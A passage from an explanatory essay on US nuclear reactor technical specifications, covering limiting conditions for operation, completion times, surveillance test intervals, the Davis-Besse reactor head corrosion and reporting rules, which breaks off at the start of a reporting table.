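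Yet the same screening allowed requirements for fire detectors, sprinklers, hose stations and fire barriers to move out of the technical specifications. This follows from the accident analysis, which doesn't count on a sprinkler to keep the core covered after a pipe break. It is harder to justify in terms of risk, since equipment that puts out a fire reduces the same danger as the instruments operators use when a fire forces them out of the control room. The fire equipment was still required, because a plant could move its requirements to a fire protection plan. But an assumption that mattered to safety could lose its place in the licence because it belonged to a different analysis.

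### The dispute over relocation

Requirements removed from the specifications went into documents the operator controls, such as the safety analysis report, the security plan or the quality assurance plan. For most of them, a separate rule, section 50.59, determines which later changes need the NRC's approval. Critics saw the move as a loss of control over the plant.

Of the 29 people and organisations that commented on the 1987 policy, 25 broadly supported it and 23 represented the industry. The three opponents mainly objected that requirements moved out of technical specifications would be harder to enforce. In 1993 the Commission accepted that some requirements would move to documents without the "direct enforceability" of technical specifications, but considered this appropriate because those requirements were less important.

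When a commenter raised the objection again before the 1995 rule, the Commission denied that the change would harm enforcement on matters significant to safety. It said it would still inspect plants and act when operators broke requirements or commitments. However, its wording suggests a difference, since it "requires compliance" with technical specifications but "expects adherence" to commitments in the operator's documents. Weaker enforcement does little harm if the relocated requirements really are minor, so whether this difference matters depends on how well the criteria sort the items.

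The objection about public participation was harder to answer. Changing a technical specification requires a licence amendment, which gives outsiders an opportunity to intervene. Marvin Lewis, a Philadelphia resident, wrote to the NRC's chairman that moving requirements out of the specifications would let operators change them without giving the public that opportunity. Grimes replied that established controls would govern the relocated requirements and identify the changes that needed NRC approval, and that the agency welcomed comments on its public notices. In 1995 the Commission added that moving a requirement out of the specifications was itself an amendment, open to public participation.

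Both answers are accurate, but neither fully addresses the complaint. The public can contest the decision to move a requirement, but once it has moved, the operator can make many later changes without an amendment, so the public doesn't get the same chance to contest them. The Commission at least partly intended this, since one purpose of the reform was to reduce amendment requests.

The Commission justified the reform by saying that specifications that had grown too large had an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety". A commenter found this odd from an agency that claimed it could quantify the risks of nuclear power, and wrote, "Perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." The Commission agreed that its methods had limits, but replied that every regulatory approach involves uncertainty and that the public would be better served if everyone concentrated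 on the most important items.

The commenter's inference is too strong, because a real effect can be hard to measure. For example, nobody records the fault that an engineer missed while distracted by an amendment about a hydrant. But the Commission did not show that the effect was large. Its notice contains evidence of more paperwork and a plausible account of how paperwork and needless shutdowns could reduce safety, so the case for the reform depended mainly on engineering judgement.

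### Limits tied to a class of equipment

On 30 March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, an optional alternative to the older licensing rules that is meant to suit many kinds of reactor. *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026) fixed minor errors in it two weeks later. Section 53.710 (eCFR, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*) requires an LCO and surveillance requirements for each piece of equipment classified as safety-related, rather than repeating the four criteria. The LCO must set the lowest performance that still keeps every design-basis accident within the safety criteria.

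Under section 53.710, the main decision about which equipment gets a limit therefore comes earlier, when the designer classifies the equipment. An engineer applying the older rule can ask whether a particular valve is on the primary success path, but one applying section 53.710 looks up the valve's class. If the designer classified the valve wrongly, the valve may have no limiting condition for operation (LCO).

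Part 53 also treats equipment that matters mainly for risk differently. It classes this equipment as "non-safety-related but safety-significant". Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the plant does not rely on it in design-basis accidents, but does rely on it for additional layers of defence or other functions important to risk. Criterion 4 could require an LCO for such equipment, whereas section 53.710 requires "control measures" outside the technical specifications. These must identify who may change the equipment's configuration and ensure that every affected part of the organisation approves. This resembles the two tiers that the NRC failed to define in 1982, with the equipment's classification now separating them.

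Besides limits on individual machines, Section 53.710 requires operating limits for the whole facility. It also requires a limit on the radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems if a design-basis accident could release enough of it to exceed the safety criteria. Such a limit makes sense for any reactor design, whereas Criterion 1 would be of little use for a reactor without a pressurised coolant circuit.

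In 2024, the NRC proposed leaving the limits on routine radioactive discharges out of Part 53's technical specifications and putting similar requirements in a radiation protection programme. In 1988, NRC staff had wanted to remove these limits from existing reactors' specifications, but a separate regulation required them to stay.

### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

Safety analyses depend on some assumptions that no operating limit can protect. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, had assumed a maximum tsunami height. On 11 March 2011, a great earthquake struck offshore, and the reactors that were running shut down automatically. A tsunami far higher than the assumed maximum then flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment that the cooling systems needed, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

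A limiting condition for operation (LCO) on sea level would not have prevented the Fukushima accident. An LCO works only if the operator can detect that a condition no longer holds and then act to make the plant safer. River temperature meets both requirements. It rises slowly enough to measure, and if it goes too high, the operator can shut the reactor down and give the decay heat time to fall. A tsunami arrives too quickly for that. When the tsunami reached Fukushima, the reactors had already shut down, which is the last resort under an LCO, but they still needed cooling.

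The NRC staff's exception for flood-prone plants would have given only limited protection. An LCO can require watertight doors to be closed and pumps to be ready, but they are built for the flood height that the designers assumed. A plant could pass every inspection of this equipment and still be overwhelmed by a larger wave. To correct the assumed flood height, engineers had to reassess the hazard from the sea early enough to build higher defences, move the vulnerable equipment or close the plant.

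## What must the operator do when a limit is not met?

When a plant does not meet a limiting condition for operation (LCO), the specifications usually require the operator to take remedial action first, and to shut down only if that fails. Each action has a deadline, called the completion time, which ranges from minutes to weeks.

### One diesel generator out of service

The accident analysis allows for the grid failing at the worst moment, so each of the plant's two trains of safety equipment has its own emergency diesel generator. In Babcock and Wilcox plants, the diesel starts automatically if the coolant pressure indicates an accident or the voltage on its train drops (NRC, 2001). LCO 3.8.1 of the NRC's Westinghouse standard requires two operable diesels and two operable grid connections in Modes 1 to 4. These modes range from full power to hot shutdown, when the chain reaction has stopped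 but the coolant is still between 200 and 350 °F.

Suppose a mechanic finds a cracked fuel line on one diesel. The clock normally starts when the senior licensed operator responsible for the shift determines that the LCO is not met, even if the line cracked earlier. Routine test starts are a month apart, so the diesel could already have been useless for weeks.

| Hours after the operator finds the LCO not met | Required action |
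|---|---|
| 1, then every 8 | Check that the grid connections are correctly lined up and live |
| 24 | Establish that the other diesel does not have the same fault, or start it to show that it works |
| 72 | Repair the failed diesel |
| 78 | If the repair is late: have the chain reaction stopped (Mode 3) |
| 84 | If the repair is late: be in hot shutdown (Mode 4) |

The early checks confirm that the plant still has the protection it now depends on. With one diesel out of service, the grid is the only supply left for that train. The 24-hour action guards against a defect shared by both trains. If the fuel line cracked because it came from a bad batch, the second diesel may soon fail in the same way.

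A further action covers faults that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the failed diesel provides backup power to pump A, while pump B, its counterpart on the other train, is also broken. Pump A still runs on grid power, but if the grid fails, neither pump will work. Within four hours of discovering this combination, the operator must declare pump A inoperable. Both pumps then count as lost, so the stricter deadlines for losing both apply.

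If the mechanic finishes at hour 70, the LCO is met and the remaining actions no longer apply. If the repair takes until hour 75, the operator can stop the shutdown partway and return to power. An operator who keeps running the plant past the deadline violates the licence and has to report it.

The deadlines shorten as more power sources fail:

| Out of service | Time to restore one of them |
|---|---|
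| One grid connection, or one diesel | 72 hours |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours |
| One grid connection and one diesel | 12 hours |
| Both diesels | 2 hours |
| Any three of the four | None: begin the default shutdown |

The specifications are far stricter about losing both diesels than about losing both grid connections, because without the diesels, the accident in the analysis would leave the pumps with no power.

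Instead of repairing a fault, the operator can sometimes show that the plant is safe with it. If one control rod is more than 12 steps out of line with its group, the operator can keep the reactor running, but must within an hour either confirm that the rods can still shut it down with enough margin or start adding boron. The operator must also reduce power to 75 percent within two hours and measure the core's power distribution within 72 hours. Within five days, engineers must re-evaluate the safety analyses, which assumed an aligned rod, and confirm that the results remain valid for running with the rod out of line.

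### The default shutdown

No author of specifications can list every combination of broken equipment. LCO 3.0.3 covers the rest. It applies when the specifications contain no action for the situation, when the operator has not completed the listed actions and nothing else is prescribed, or when an action refers to it directly. The operator has one hour to begin a shutdown and must reach:

- Mode 3, with the chain reaction stopped, within 7 hours
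- Mode 4, hot shutdown, within 13 hours
- Mode 5, cold shutdown, with the coolant at 200 °F or less, within 37 hours.

All the time limits run from the same starting point, so a crew that reaches Mode 3 early has more time for the next step. The crew can stop the shutdown as soon as a repair brings the plant back within an LCO or into a condition for which the specifications list an action.

The earlier version gave operators of pressurized water reactors one hour to stop the chain reaction. It appeared as model text in the NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all operators of power reactors. The present seven hours allow a crew to reduce power gradually.

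The default shutdown required by LCO 3.0.3 does not help with every limit. If the water over the used fuel in the storage pool falls below 23 feet, stopping the reactor does not refill the pool. The standard therefore exempts this limit from LCO 3.0.3 and requires the operator to stop moving used fuel in the pool immediately.

Overlapping faults need their own rules, because otherwise an operator could keep restarting the clock. Suppose a system has two pumps and a completion time of seven days when one is out. The first pump fails on day 0 and the second on day 5, which puts the plant into LCO 3.0.3. Hours later the crew repairs the first pump, leaving only the second out. The deadline for the second pump is day 8, because the original clock has been running since day 0 and the operator can add at most 24 hours to it. A new seven-day period for the second pump would have run to day 12.

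Completion times still leave a gap when an LCO covers two different functions. An operator could repair a train of one function just after a train of the other fails, then let the first fail again, and so on. The NRC acknowledges in the standard that a plant could alternate like this indefinitely without meeting the LCO. It calls this inconsistent with the basis of the completion times and requires administrative controls to limit the total time the LCO goes unmet. Some licences have used a fixed limit, such as 14 days from the discovery that the LCO was not met.

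### Why can a plant run with one train missing?

The safety analysis assumed that both trains were intact when the accident began, yet the operator may run the plant for three days with one diesel generator out of service.

The NRC's 1980 letter explains why. LCOs preserve the single-failure criterion by requiring every redundant part of a safety system to be operable. The time allowed for an outage is "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion". If a pipe breaks and the grid fails during those three days, the remaining diesel can still power enough equipment to cool the core, but the plant could not withstand another failure. The NRC accepts this because an accident and a second failure are unlikely to coincide in so short a period. An operator may also use the allowance to take a working diesel out of service for planned maintenance.

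The operator's obligations depend on whether equipment counts as operable. Under the NRC's definition, equipment is operable only if it has the lubrication and all other support it needs to perform its specified safety function, so a pump in perfect condition is inoperable if the water that cools its bearings has stopped.

The 1980 definition required both normal *and* emergency power. Read literally, it would have meant that one failed diesel made every pump, valve and fan on its train inoperable, each with its own LCO and deadline, some perhaps shorter than the diesel's 72 hours. The 1980 letter avoided this with a special rule that let equipment count as operable on one power source if its counterparts on the other train were working. The current definition requires normal *or* emergency power, and the four-hour action described above applies when the counterparts are not working.

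A similar rule covers other kinds of support, such as cooling water. When equipment fails its LCO only because a support system has failed, the operator follows only the actions for the support system. The operator must also check whether the plant has lost a safety function altogether, and if it has, the stricter actions apply.

A relaxed single-failure criterion does not explain every completion time. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013), a public guide on the Union of Concerned Scientists website, explains the LCO for the accumulator tanks at a plant that has four. The analysis assumes that the water from one tank escapes through the broken pipe and that the water from the other three is enough. If water from fewer than three reaches the reactor, the plant could exceed the limits on cladding temperature and oxidation.

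A plant with one accumulator out of service may therefore have no margin even for the first failure. If the pipe breaks in a part of the circuit served by a working accumulator, only two accumulators are left to cool the core. The specifications still allow 24 hours to fix the problem. Similarly, they allow two hours with both diesel generators out of service. In both cases the plant is relying on the accident not happening, and the main protection is that the period is short.

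Lochbaum suggests using completion times to judge the relative importance of equipment. An accumulator may have the wrong boron concentration for 72 hours, but any other defect for only 24. All three of the required valves that release steam to the atmosphere may be out of service for 24 hours, the same time as a single accumulator, so the valves presumably matter less. The ranking is rough, because the NRC also meant completion times to let staff repair the equipment. In its letter, the NRC tied their length only to "overall system reliability considerations", which leaves a good deal to judgement.

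### Setting the time by risk

A probabilistic risk assessment offers a way to calculate the time. Removing a diesel from its model raises the core damage frequency, in accidents per year, from *F*₀ to *F*₁, and the added risk grows with the length of the outage *T*:

added risk = (*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *T*.

Suppose the frequency rises from 1 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000 a year, and take one in a million as the added risk allowed for a single outage. Then

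*T* = 0.000001 / (0.00006 − 0.00001) = 0.02 years, or 7.3 days.

In this illustration, the fixed 72-hour limit uses about 40% of the one-in-a-million allowance. An allowance ten times larger would give 73 days.

The calculation can also handle faults that arrive one after another. Suppose that after four days without the diesel, a pump fails and the added frequency rises from 5 to 20 in 100,000 a year. The first four days have used about 55% of the allowance. At the higher rate, the remaining 45% lasts 20 hours, so the deadline moves from 7.3 days to about 4.8.

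The NRC's standard includes an optional programme of this kind, which lets an operator calculate a "risk-informed completion time" and use it in place of the fixed one. This time can never exceed 30 days, however low the calculated risk. The operator must recalculate it whenever the state of the plant changes. This must be done before any planned change, and after an unexpected failure it must be done within 12 hours or the action's ordinary completion time, whichever is shorter. If the new result is less than the time already elapsed, the shutdown deadlines start immediately. In the example with the failed pump, an operator who took the full 12 hours to recalculate would have used more than half of the remaining time.

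The programme is now widely used. By the end of September 2025 the industry had submitted 71 applications, counted by reactor unit, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The agency had approved 65 and was reviewing the other six.

An operator can also use a risk assessment to justify a permanent change to a specification. The NRC's guidance for this is Regulatory Guide 1.177, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (revision 2, 2021), which sets out three tiers. The applicant first compares the added risk with numerical guidelines, then looks for dangerous combinations of equipment that could be out of service together, and finally shows that the plant has a programme for catching such combinations as they arise. The second and third tiers are needed because the average risk may rise only modestly even when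 the risk is very high for a few hours.

### When shutting down is the riskier choice

Cold shutdown is not always the safest state for a reactor. Cooling the plant that far removes the steam that drives some of its pumps, which are especially valuable when the fault is in the electricity supply. It also puts more demand on the systems that remove decay heat and means a full restart afterwards. Regulators and operators long believed that cold shutdown was the safest state, and most specifications required it when a limit was not met. They had recognised the mistake by the early 1990s, as the NRC's *Notice of Opportunity To Comment on Model Safety Evaluation* (2005) recounts for boiling water reactors.

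If going down, making the repair and restarting adds a risk *R*, then staying at power for the repair is safer as long as

(*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *T* < *R*.

A fixed completion time followed by cold shutdown does not account for *R*. The NRC's 2005 notice proposed a partial remedy by changing the end state, the condition in which the plant waits for the repair. Under the old rule, a boiling water reactor with one or two faulty safety/relief valves had 14 days to fix them. After that, it had 12 hours to reach hot shutdown and 36 to reach cold shutdown. Under the proposal, it could stay in hot shutdown until the repair was complete.

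The NRC allowed operators to wait in hot shutdown only under certain conditions. The fault generally had to involve a single train or one operating limit, the operator had to be waiting in order to fix it and return to power, and the repair had to be short, typically two or three days and never more than a week. If the coolant pressure stayed above 500 psig for more than 12 hours, the operator also had to assess and manage that risk. The NRC concluded that waiting in hot shutdown under these conditions did not make the plant less safe.

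Schrader, Browning and colleagues, in *TSTF Response to Letter from B. W. Miller (NRC)*, pursued the equivalent change for Westinghouse plants. As a result, under the current Westinghouse standard, a shutdown for inoperable diesels ends in Mode 4, although LCO 3.8.1 still applies there. The plant stays in Mode 4, formally outside its LCO, because cooling it further could do more harm than good.

This created a loophole. A general rule lets an operator enter a mode with an LCO unmet if the actions for that mode allow the plant to stay there indefinitely. An end state has no further deadline, so an operator starting up from cold could have cited the rule to heat the plant into hot shutdown with the equipment still broken. In 2009 the NRC asked the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, to close the loophole in a similar proposal, and the group added a restriction to every affected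 action. The diesel specification has the same restriction for entry into Mode 4.

Sometimes a crew needs only a few more hours to finish a repair when the completion time runs out. The operator can then ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the agency agrees not to enforce a particular specification for a stated period. The operator has to persuade the agency that continuing to operate the plant is no more dangerous to the public than complying. The specification does not change, and the plant still does not meet it.

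An operator who wants lasting relief needs a licence amendment. The NRC reported that in July 2025 Diablo Canyon, a plant in California, requested one for its diesel specification through a streamlined process for matters of very low safety significance. The plant sought a new completion time for declaring certain diesel-supported equipment inoperable.

Neither route helps in an emergency that leaves no time to ask. Section 50.54(x) of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the operator depart from a licence condition or technical specification when this is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the rules is apparent. A senior licensed operator must approve the departure. The rule exists because specifications come from an analysis of particular accidents, and obeying them in a situation that nobody analysed could make matters worse.

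### Does flexibility erode the limits?

All these provisions let a plant run, or wait, outside the conditions its analysis assumed. Each can be defended separately, but their combined effect is still a concern. A diesel generator that once had to be back in service within three days may now be out for up to thirty. A deadline that can move also gives management less reason to keep spare parts and mechanics at hand than a short, fixed one does. The operator runs the risk calculation that sets the deadline, and profits from a longer one. And the rules on completion times and end states both turned out to have loopholes that could have let a plant keep running, or start up, with broken equipment.

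Before the NRC imposes a new requirement, it formally analyzes the costs and benefits, quantifying them as far as possible. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a slide presentation critical of the agency, alleges that the NRC does nothing comparable before it tolerates a breach of an existing requirement. The presentation lists enforcement discretion over a technical specification as an exception, because that process is formal. On this account, breaches of other rules that the agency tolerates informally are a greater danger than officially permitted departures from technical specifications.

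The case for flexibility is strongest for end states, because the old rule rested on a mistaken belief about which condition was safest. Keeping it would have looked strict but been less safe. Risk-informed times also have an advantage over fixed ones because they account for everything that is out of service at once, whereas a fixed time is usually based on one system. The LCO stays the same in either case, and the 30-day cap applies even if the model shows almost no added risk.

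The argument is weaker for the length of the times. In the NRC's example of the programme, the operator keeps the original seven days whatever the calculation shows, and a favourable result adds time. During those seven days, a separate regulation, the maintenance rule, guards against dangerous combinations by requiring operators to assess and manage the added risk before they start maintenance. A longer outage improves safety only if it avoids a riskier shutdown. Whether it does depends on the quality of the plant's risk model, including how well it represents shared defects and human error, which are among the hardest things to estimate.

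## How does the operator check that the assumptions still hold?

The time allowed for a repair starts only when someone knows that the plant no longer meets a limit. Operators find hidden faults through the tests that surveillance requirements call for, but each kind of test misses some faults.

### Three tests of one instrument

After an accident, a monitor in the containment measures hydrogen from overheated cladding. Draft guidance that Marcus (1993) released in *Associated Documents for Proposed Generic Letter on Reduced Testing Requirements* includes three tests for this monitor:

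- Channel check, every 12 hours. An operator looks at the reading and judges whether it makes sense, where possible by comparing it with other instruments.
- Functional test, every 92 days. A technician feeds in an artificial signal and checks that the electronics and alarms respond.
- Calibration, once per refuelling interval. A technician exposes the monitor to gas containing 1 percent hydrogen, then 4 percent, and corrects the readings.

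If the sensor stops responding to hydrogen, it still passes the channel check, because there is no hydrogen in normal operation and zero is the right reading. It may also pass the functional test, since an artificial signal can bypass the sensor. Calibration with real gas would reveal the fault, but it happens only once every year or two.

Operators also run functional tests on machinery. In a pressurized water reactor, they move each withdrawn control rod at least ten steps to show that it isn't stuck. Some boiling water reactors inject boron through explosive valves, which can fire only once. Technicians fire one and replace its charge with another from the same batch, or from a batch that has passed its own sample firing. The evidence that the new charge will work is therefore indirect, like evidence about an AI component from a sample of inputs.

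Pipes and vessels don't perform an action on demand, so staff inspect them for cracks, leaks and corrosion by eye or with methods such as ultrasound, which can find a crack before it leaks.

### Failed tests and forgotten ones

If equipment fails a surveillance test, its LCO is not met and the required actions begin. Under a general rule called SR 3.0.1, the same happens in principle if nobody does the test on time. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants Bases* (2005) add that if staff know that equipment such as a pump is broken, they cannot call it operable just because it passed its last test.

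Two rules relax the test deadlines. SR 3.0.2 lets the operator extend most test intervals by 25 percent, because plant conditions may not suit a test when it falls due. If a test was missed, SR 3.0.3 gives the operator 24 hours from discovery, or the length of the normal interval if that is longer, to do it before declaring the equipment inoperable. The operator must manage the risk of waiting, and the NRC expects the test at the first reasonable opportunity. If the equipment fails the test, the completion times start immediately.

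A test due every 92 days can be done as late as day 115 with the extension. If staff overlook it and notice on day 130, the delay period runs to day 222.

Without SR 3.0.3, a scheduling mistake could force a plant to shut down even though its equipment works. The NRC defends allowing a delay partly by arguing that the test will most probably show that the equipment works. That is true of any reliable equipment, so it doesn't establish how long a delay is safe. The safe length depends on how fast hidden faults accumulate.

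### Choosing the interval

Suppose an idle pump develops hidden faults at a constant rate of *r* per hour, and a test has just shown that it works. The chance that it is broken *t* hours later is 1 − e^(−*rt*), which is close to *rt* while that product is small. With a test every *T* hours, the chance climbs from zero after one test to about *rT* just before the next. Its average is

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *rt* d*t* = *rT*/2.

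If *r* is 1 in 100,000 per hour, the pump is unavailable on average 0.37 percent of the time with monthly tests (every 730 hours) and 1.1 percent with quarterly tests. If staff forget to test the pump until day 222, the chance that it is broken by then is about 5 percent.

The interval matters more for a pair of pumps. If their faults are independent and staff test both at the same time, the average chance that both are broken is (*rT*)²/3. Moving from monthly to quarterly tests multiplies that chance by nine, from about 2 in 100,000 to 16 in 100,000. Testing the pumps alternately, half an interval apart, cuts the average by more than a third, to 5(*rT*)²/24. Many specifications require such staggered tests. The benefit is smaller for a defect that disables both pumps at once, although staggering still gives staff an earlier chance to find it.

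Very frequent tests have costs of their own. If each test takes the pump out of service for two hours, the pump loses a further 2/*T* of its time:

| Test interval | Unavailable through hidden faults | Unavailable during tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.08% | 1.19% | 1.27% |
| Monthly | 0.37% | 0.27% | 0.64% |
| Quarterly | 1.10% | 0.09% | 1.19% |

In this illustration, weekly tests leave the pump less available than quarterly ones. For a test lasting *τ* hours, the best interval is √(2*τ*/*r*), which is about 26 days here. The calculation leaves out wear from repeated starts and the chance that a mistake during a test trips the reactor, both of which would make the best interval longer.

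In a 1992 study, NUREG-1366, NRC staff examined the tests that specifications require while a reactor is at power. According to the NRC's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993), they found that most of the testing was important and that only a small fraction of the test intervals warranted relaxing. Relaxing those would improve safety, reduce wear on equipment and free staff for other work.

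Under the draft guidance released by Marcus, control rod movement tests in pressurized water reactors went from monthly to quarterly, as did the functional test of the hydrogen monitor. Relay tests that carried a high risk at power could wait for a shutdown. For one set of valves in boiling water reactors, a review of how the system had performed after each real trip replaced a quarterly test. Operators were not to propose a longer interval if their own experience with the equipment gave them reason not to.

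The NRC went further in July 2009, when its *Notice of Availability of Technical Specification Improvement To Relocate Surveillance Frequencies* (2009) offered operators a model amendment, TSTF-425. The amendment keeps the tests in the licence but moves their intervals to a document that the operator controls through a "surveillance frequency control program". According to the NRC, the operator must follow an industry method, NEI 04-10, to change an interval, and the new interval must satisfy quantitative and qualitative criteria. Limerick, a plant in Pennsylvania, tried the programme first, and by early 2022 every operating US power reactor had approval for such a programme.

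The change renews the dispute about relocation more sharply. An operator who triples the interval between tests also triples the pump's average unavailability from hidden faults, while the wording of the test in the licence stays the same. The main protection is the quality of the operator's analysis. Li and Billings, in *Surveillance Frequency Control Program Implementing Insights*, report that the Callaway plant in Missouri gained approval in July 2011 but had extended only two intervals by December 2017. Effort may be one reason, since the NRC describes evaluating a change as resource-intensive.

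### Faults that a test misses

The formula *rT*/2 assumes that the test catches every fault. If it catches only a fraction *c*, and the rest stay hidden until a more thorough test every *T*₂ hours, average unavailability becomes

*c* × *rT*/2 + (1 − *c*) × *rT*₂/2.

Suppose a monthly test catches 90 percent of faults and a thorough test every 18 months catches the rest. The first term is 0.33 percent and the second is 0.66 percent. The 10 percent of faults that the monthly test misses account for two-thirds of the total, and running the monthly test more often would not reduce that 0.66 percent.

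At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, a routine measurement missed one kind of fault almost completely. The plant's specifications set two limits on leaks from the coolant system. They allowed the usual gallon a minute from unidentified sources, and none through the pressure boundary, the metal wall of the system itself. If the operator found a leak through that wall, it had six hours to bring the plant to hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped, and another 30 to reach cold shutdown.

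The difference between the limits makes sense because a slow leak from a valve seal is usually only a nuisance, whereas a leak through metal means that a barrier is failing. But the routine measurement recorded how much water was escaping, not where it came from, so a small leak through the metal could break the second limit while the measured total stayed well within the first.

### The hole in the reactor head

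The head is the steel lid bolted to the top of the reactor vessel. At Davis-Besse it was 6.63 inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining, and 69 nozzles for the control rods passed through it. Coolant seeped out through a long crack in nozzle 3 and left behind boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published in September 2002, estimated that the cavity began to form in the later 1990s and probably grew over several years.

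Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse normally averaged less than 0.1 gallons a minute over a month. The monthly average peaked at 0.8 during a period when the operator had altered some relief valve piping, and ranged between 0.1 and 0.3 from mid-1999 to February 2002. Experiments had already shown that boric acid solution could corrode about 4 inches of steel a year, at leak rates too small for plants' detection systems to measure directly. At that speed, corrosion would go through the reactor vessel head in about 20 months, less than the two years between the plant's refuelling outages.

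The plant shut down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and to inspect the nozzles. According to the NRC Inspector General's report, reproduced in *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013), five nozzles had a total of 24 cracks, nine of which went all the way through the wall. On 5 March, as workers withdrew the machine they were using to repair nozzle 3, the nozzle tipped sideways. In an undamaged head, more than six inches of steel would have held it upright.

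Next to the nozzle was a cavity about 5 inches long, 4 to 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep. The NRC task force put its surface area at 20 to 30 square inches. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold back water at about 2,150 psig, which it was not designed to do. If the lining had burst, it would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

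### Evidence below the limit

The leak did leave other traces. In the last four months of 1998, unidentified leakage rose about tenfold. The operator blamed the relief valves, whose leakage now vented into the containment through the altered piping. After workers restored the piping in May 1999, unidentified leakage remained three to five times its earlier average. The specifications didn't require the operator to respond to a rise as long as unidentified leakage stayed below a gallon a minute.

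Boric acid also coated the containment's air coolers, which staff cleaned 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002. The relief valves were a poor explanation for this, because they released steam, which carries much less boron than the water elsewhere in the circuit. The radiation monitors that helped to detect leaks were clogging too, and staff at times had to change their filters every day instead of once a month. In May 1999 the filters began to turn reddish-brown. A laboratory found fine iron oxide on them and thought it had probably come from "a very small steam leak".

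Davis-Besse's operator mostly dealt with the effects of the fouling rather than its cause. It put air filters in the containment and moved the monitors' sampling points. It also asked the NRC to relax the specification for the monitors so that fouled filters would be less likely to force a shutdown, and the NRC agreed in November 1999. The NRC thus loosened a binding limit on leak detection, set under Criterion 1, while the instruments were probably responding to a real leak.

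Inspections of the head failed as well. In 1996, an engineer noted that staff could examine only 50 to 60 percent of it through the small openings available. By 2000, the deposits were so large that people on the inspection video spoke of "mountains" of boron, and the camera got stuck. Staff removed some of the deposits but left others near the centre. They attributed the deposits to leaking flanges above the head, although they had found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998. The engineering code's leak inspection, done after each refuelling, didn't require staff to remove the insulation over the head.

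The evidence supports the task force's conclusion that the event was preventable. Better instruments would have helped, but the operator and the NRC already had enough information to suspect a leak through the metal. The numerical limit made that information easier to dismiss. The NRC's regional staff told the task force that one reason they had not seen the symptoms as potentially significant was that leakage was below the limit. A reading well under a gallon a minute rules out a large leak, but it is almost no help in detecting a small one in a dangerous place.

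In 1993, the industry argued that inspections for boric acid would reveal a leaking nozzle long before corrosion became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. The argument assumed that plants would do these inspections well. The NRC never independently verified that they did, and in ten years it used its procedure for checking the inspection programmes at only 15 reactors.

### A ban that was hard to enforce

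In early 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles in the reactor vessel head. In the worst case, such a crack could let a nozzle shoot out. The NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect by 31 December. Operators found cracks at every other plant of the same make as Davis-Besse, but Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until 30 March 2002 to inspect. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down.

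The NRC staff never issued the shutdown order. FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February and, until then, to take precautions such as running it slightly cooler. According to the Inspector General, three staff members still voted for the order at a meeting on 28 November. In a second vote, everyone agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to shoot out before 16 February.

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy expense, and that the agency seemed to demand "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut down a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected both findings on behalf of the Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), arguing that safety had come first and that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion nobody knew about at the time. He was right that the cracks were within the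 range the staff had predicted.

But Meserve also acknowledged that the staff could not have based an order on a violation of the technical specifications without known leakage through the pressure boundary. They would have needed other grounds, such as a lack of reasonable assurance of safety. Operators usually discovered small leaks only after shutting down, so the ban on leakage could seldom force a shutdown. In 2001, the operator of Arkansas Nuclear One found a leaking nozzle but faced no enforcement action, because the reactor was already shut down and the operator had therefore complied with its specification. Zero was the strictest possible limit, but its effect in practice depended on whether inspections could detect a leak.

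### What changed afterwards

The NRC (2002) required its own approval before Davis-Besse could restart, and the plant stayed shut until March 2004. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The task force recommended improving the leakage requirements so that operators could tell a leak through the pressure boundary from other leakage. It also recommended giving inspectors a series of action levels, so that rising leakage would get more attention from the agency. It also wanted inspections of the bare metal around nozzles, without insulation in the way.

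In February 2003, the NRC ordered operators of pressurized water reactors to inspect the bare metal of their reactor heads and to examine the nozzles with ultrasound or other methods that can find cracks before they leak. Heads more susceptible to cracking had to be inspected more often. In 2008, the agency added permanent inspection requirements to the Code of Federal Regulations. The Westinghouse standard still allows a gallon a minute of unidentified leakage, so protection against a small leak in the head depends heavily on these inspections.

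## Which departures must be reported, and what are the reports used for?

A plant's staff learn about its faults from tests and inspections, but someone has to report a fault before the NRC can act on it or operators of similar reactors can look for it in their own plants. US rules require reports of some departures from the technical specifications but not others, with deadlines from one hour to 60 days.

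### Calls, written reports and restarts

Section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires notice by telephone. For events short of an emergency, the deadline is one, four or eight hours, depending on the type of event (Nuclear News, *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements*, 2021). Section 50.73 requires a written licensee event report within 60 days, explaining what happened and why. Many events require both the call and the written report.

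| Event | Telephone notice | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| LCO not met, but repaired within the completion time | None | None |
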